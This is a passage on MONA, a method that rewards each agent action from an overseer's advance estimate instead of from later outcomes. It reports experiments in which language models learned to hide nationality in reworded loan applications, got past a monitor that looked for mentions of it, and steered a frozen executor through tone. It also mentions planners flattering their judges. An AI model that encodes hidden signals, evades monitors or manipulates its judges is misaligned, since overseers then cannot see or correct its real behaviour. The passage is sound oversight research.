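*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to avoid long-term outcome reward even where it would work. An agent can learn a sequence of actions that earns a high reward in a way its overseers would reject if they understood it. The paper's method rewards each action using an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, and passes no reward from later actions back to it. The overseer may spend months on the estimate and hire a research team, but may not use the action's observed consequences.

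Farquhar and colleagues had a language model rewrite loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewritten text alone. They constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, so its decisions still depended on nationality. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. When the model was trained with MONA instead, its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

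Another test closely resembles the planner-executor setup. A frozen model made the loan decision, and the model that rewrote the application was rewarded based on the outcome. The hidden signals appeared again, because the rewriting model learned to steer the frozen one through its tone. A planner that acts only once can therefore still learn to manipulate its executor if its reward depends on the result.

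An outcome predictor doesn't fully avoid this. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if the overseer relied on a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward without telling anyone why. A predictor that learns from past launches could similarly reward a trick.

Using MONA means giving up strategies that work for reasons no overseer can see, such as the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. A planner trained this way can also still learn to flatter its judges. Farquhar and colleagues considered the method probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended trying better monitoring first. They would use MONA where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

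Forgoing outcome training sacrifices less when a planner only advises, because a client has little use for a plan that nobody can explain. The company can train such a planner on advance evaluation and launch a random sample of its plans to check whether those the judges rate highest earn more. If it then uses the results to choose among eight planners, outcomes still influence which one it keeps, but that choice carries at most three bits of information, compared with up to 15 bits from a training round of 200 launches.
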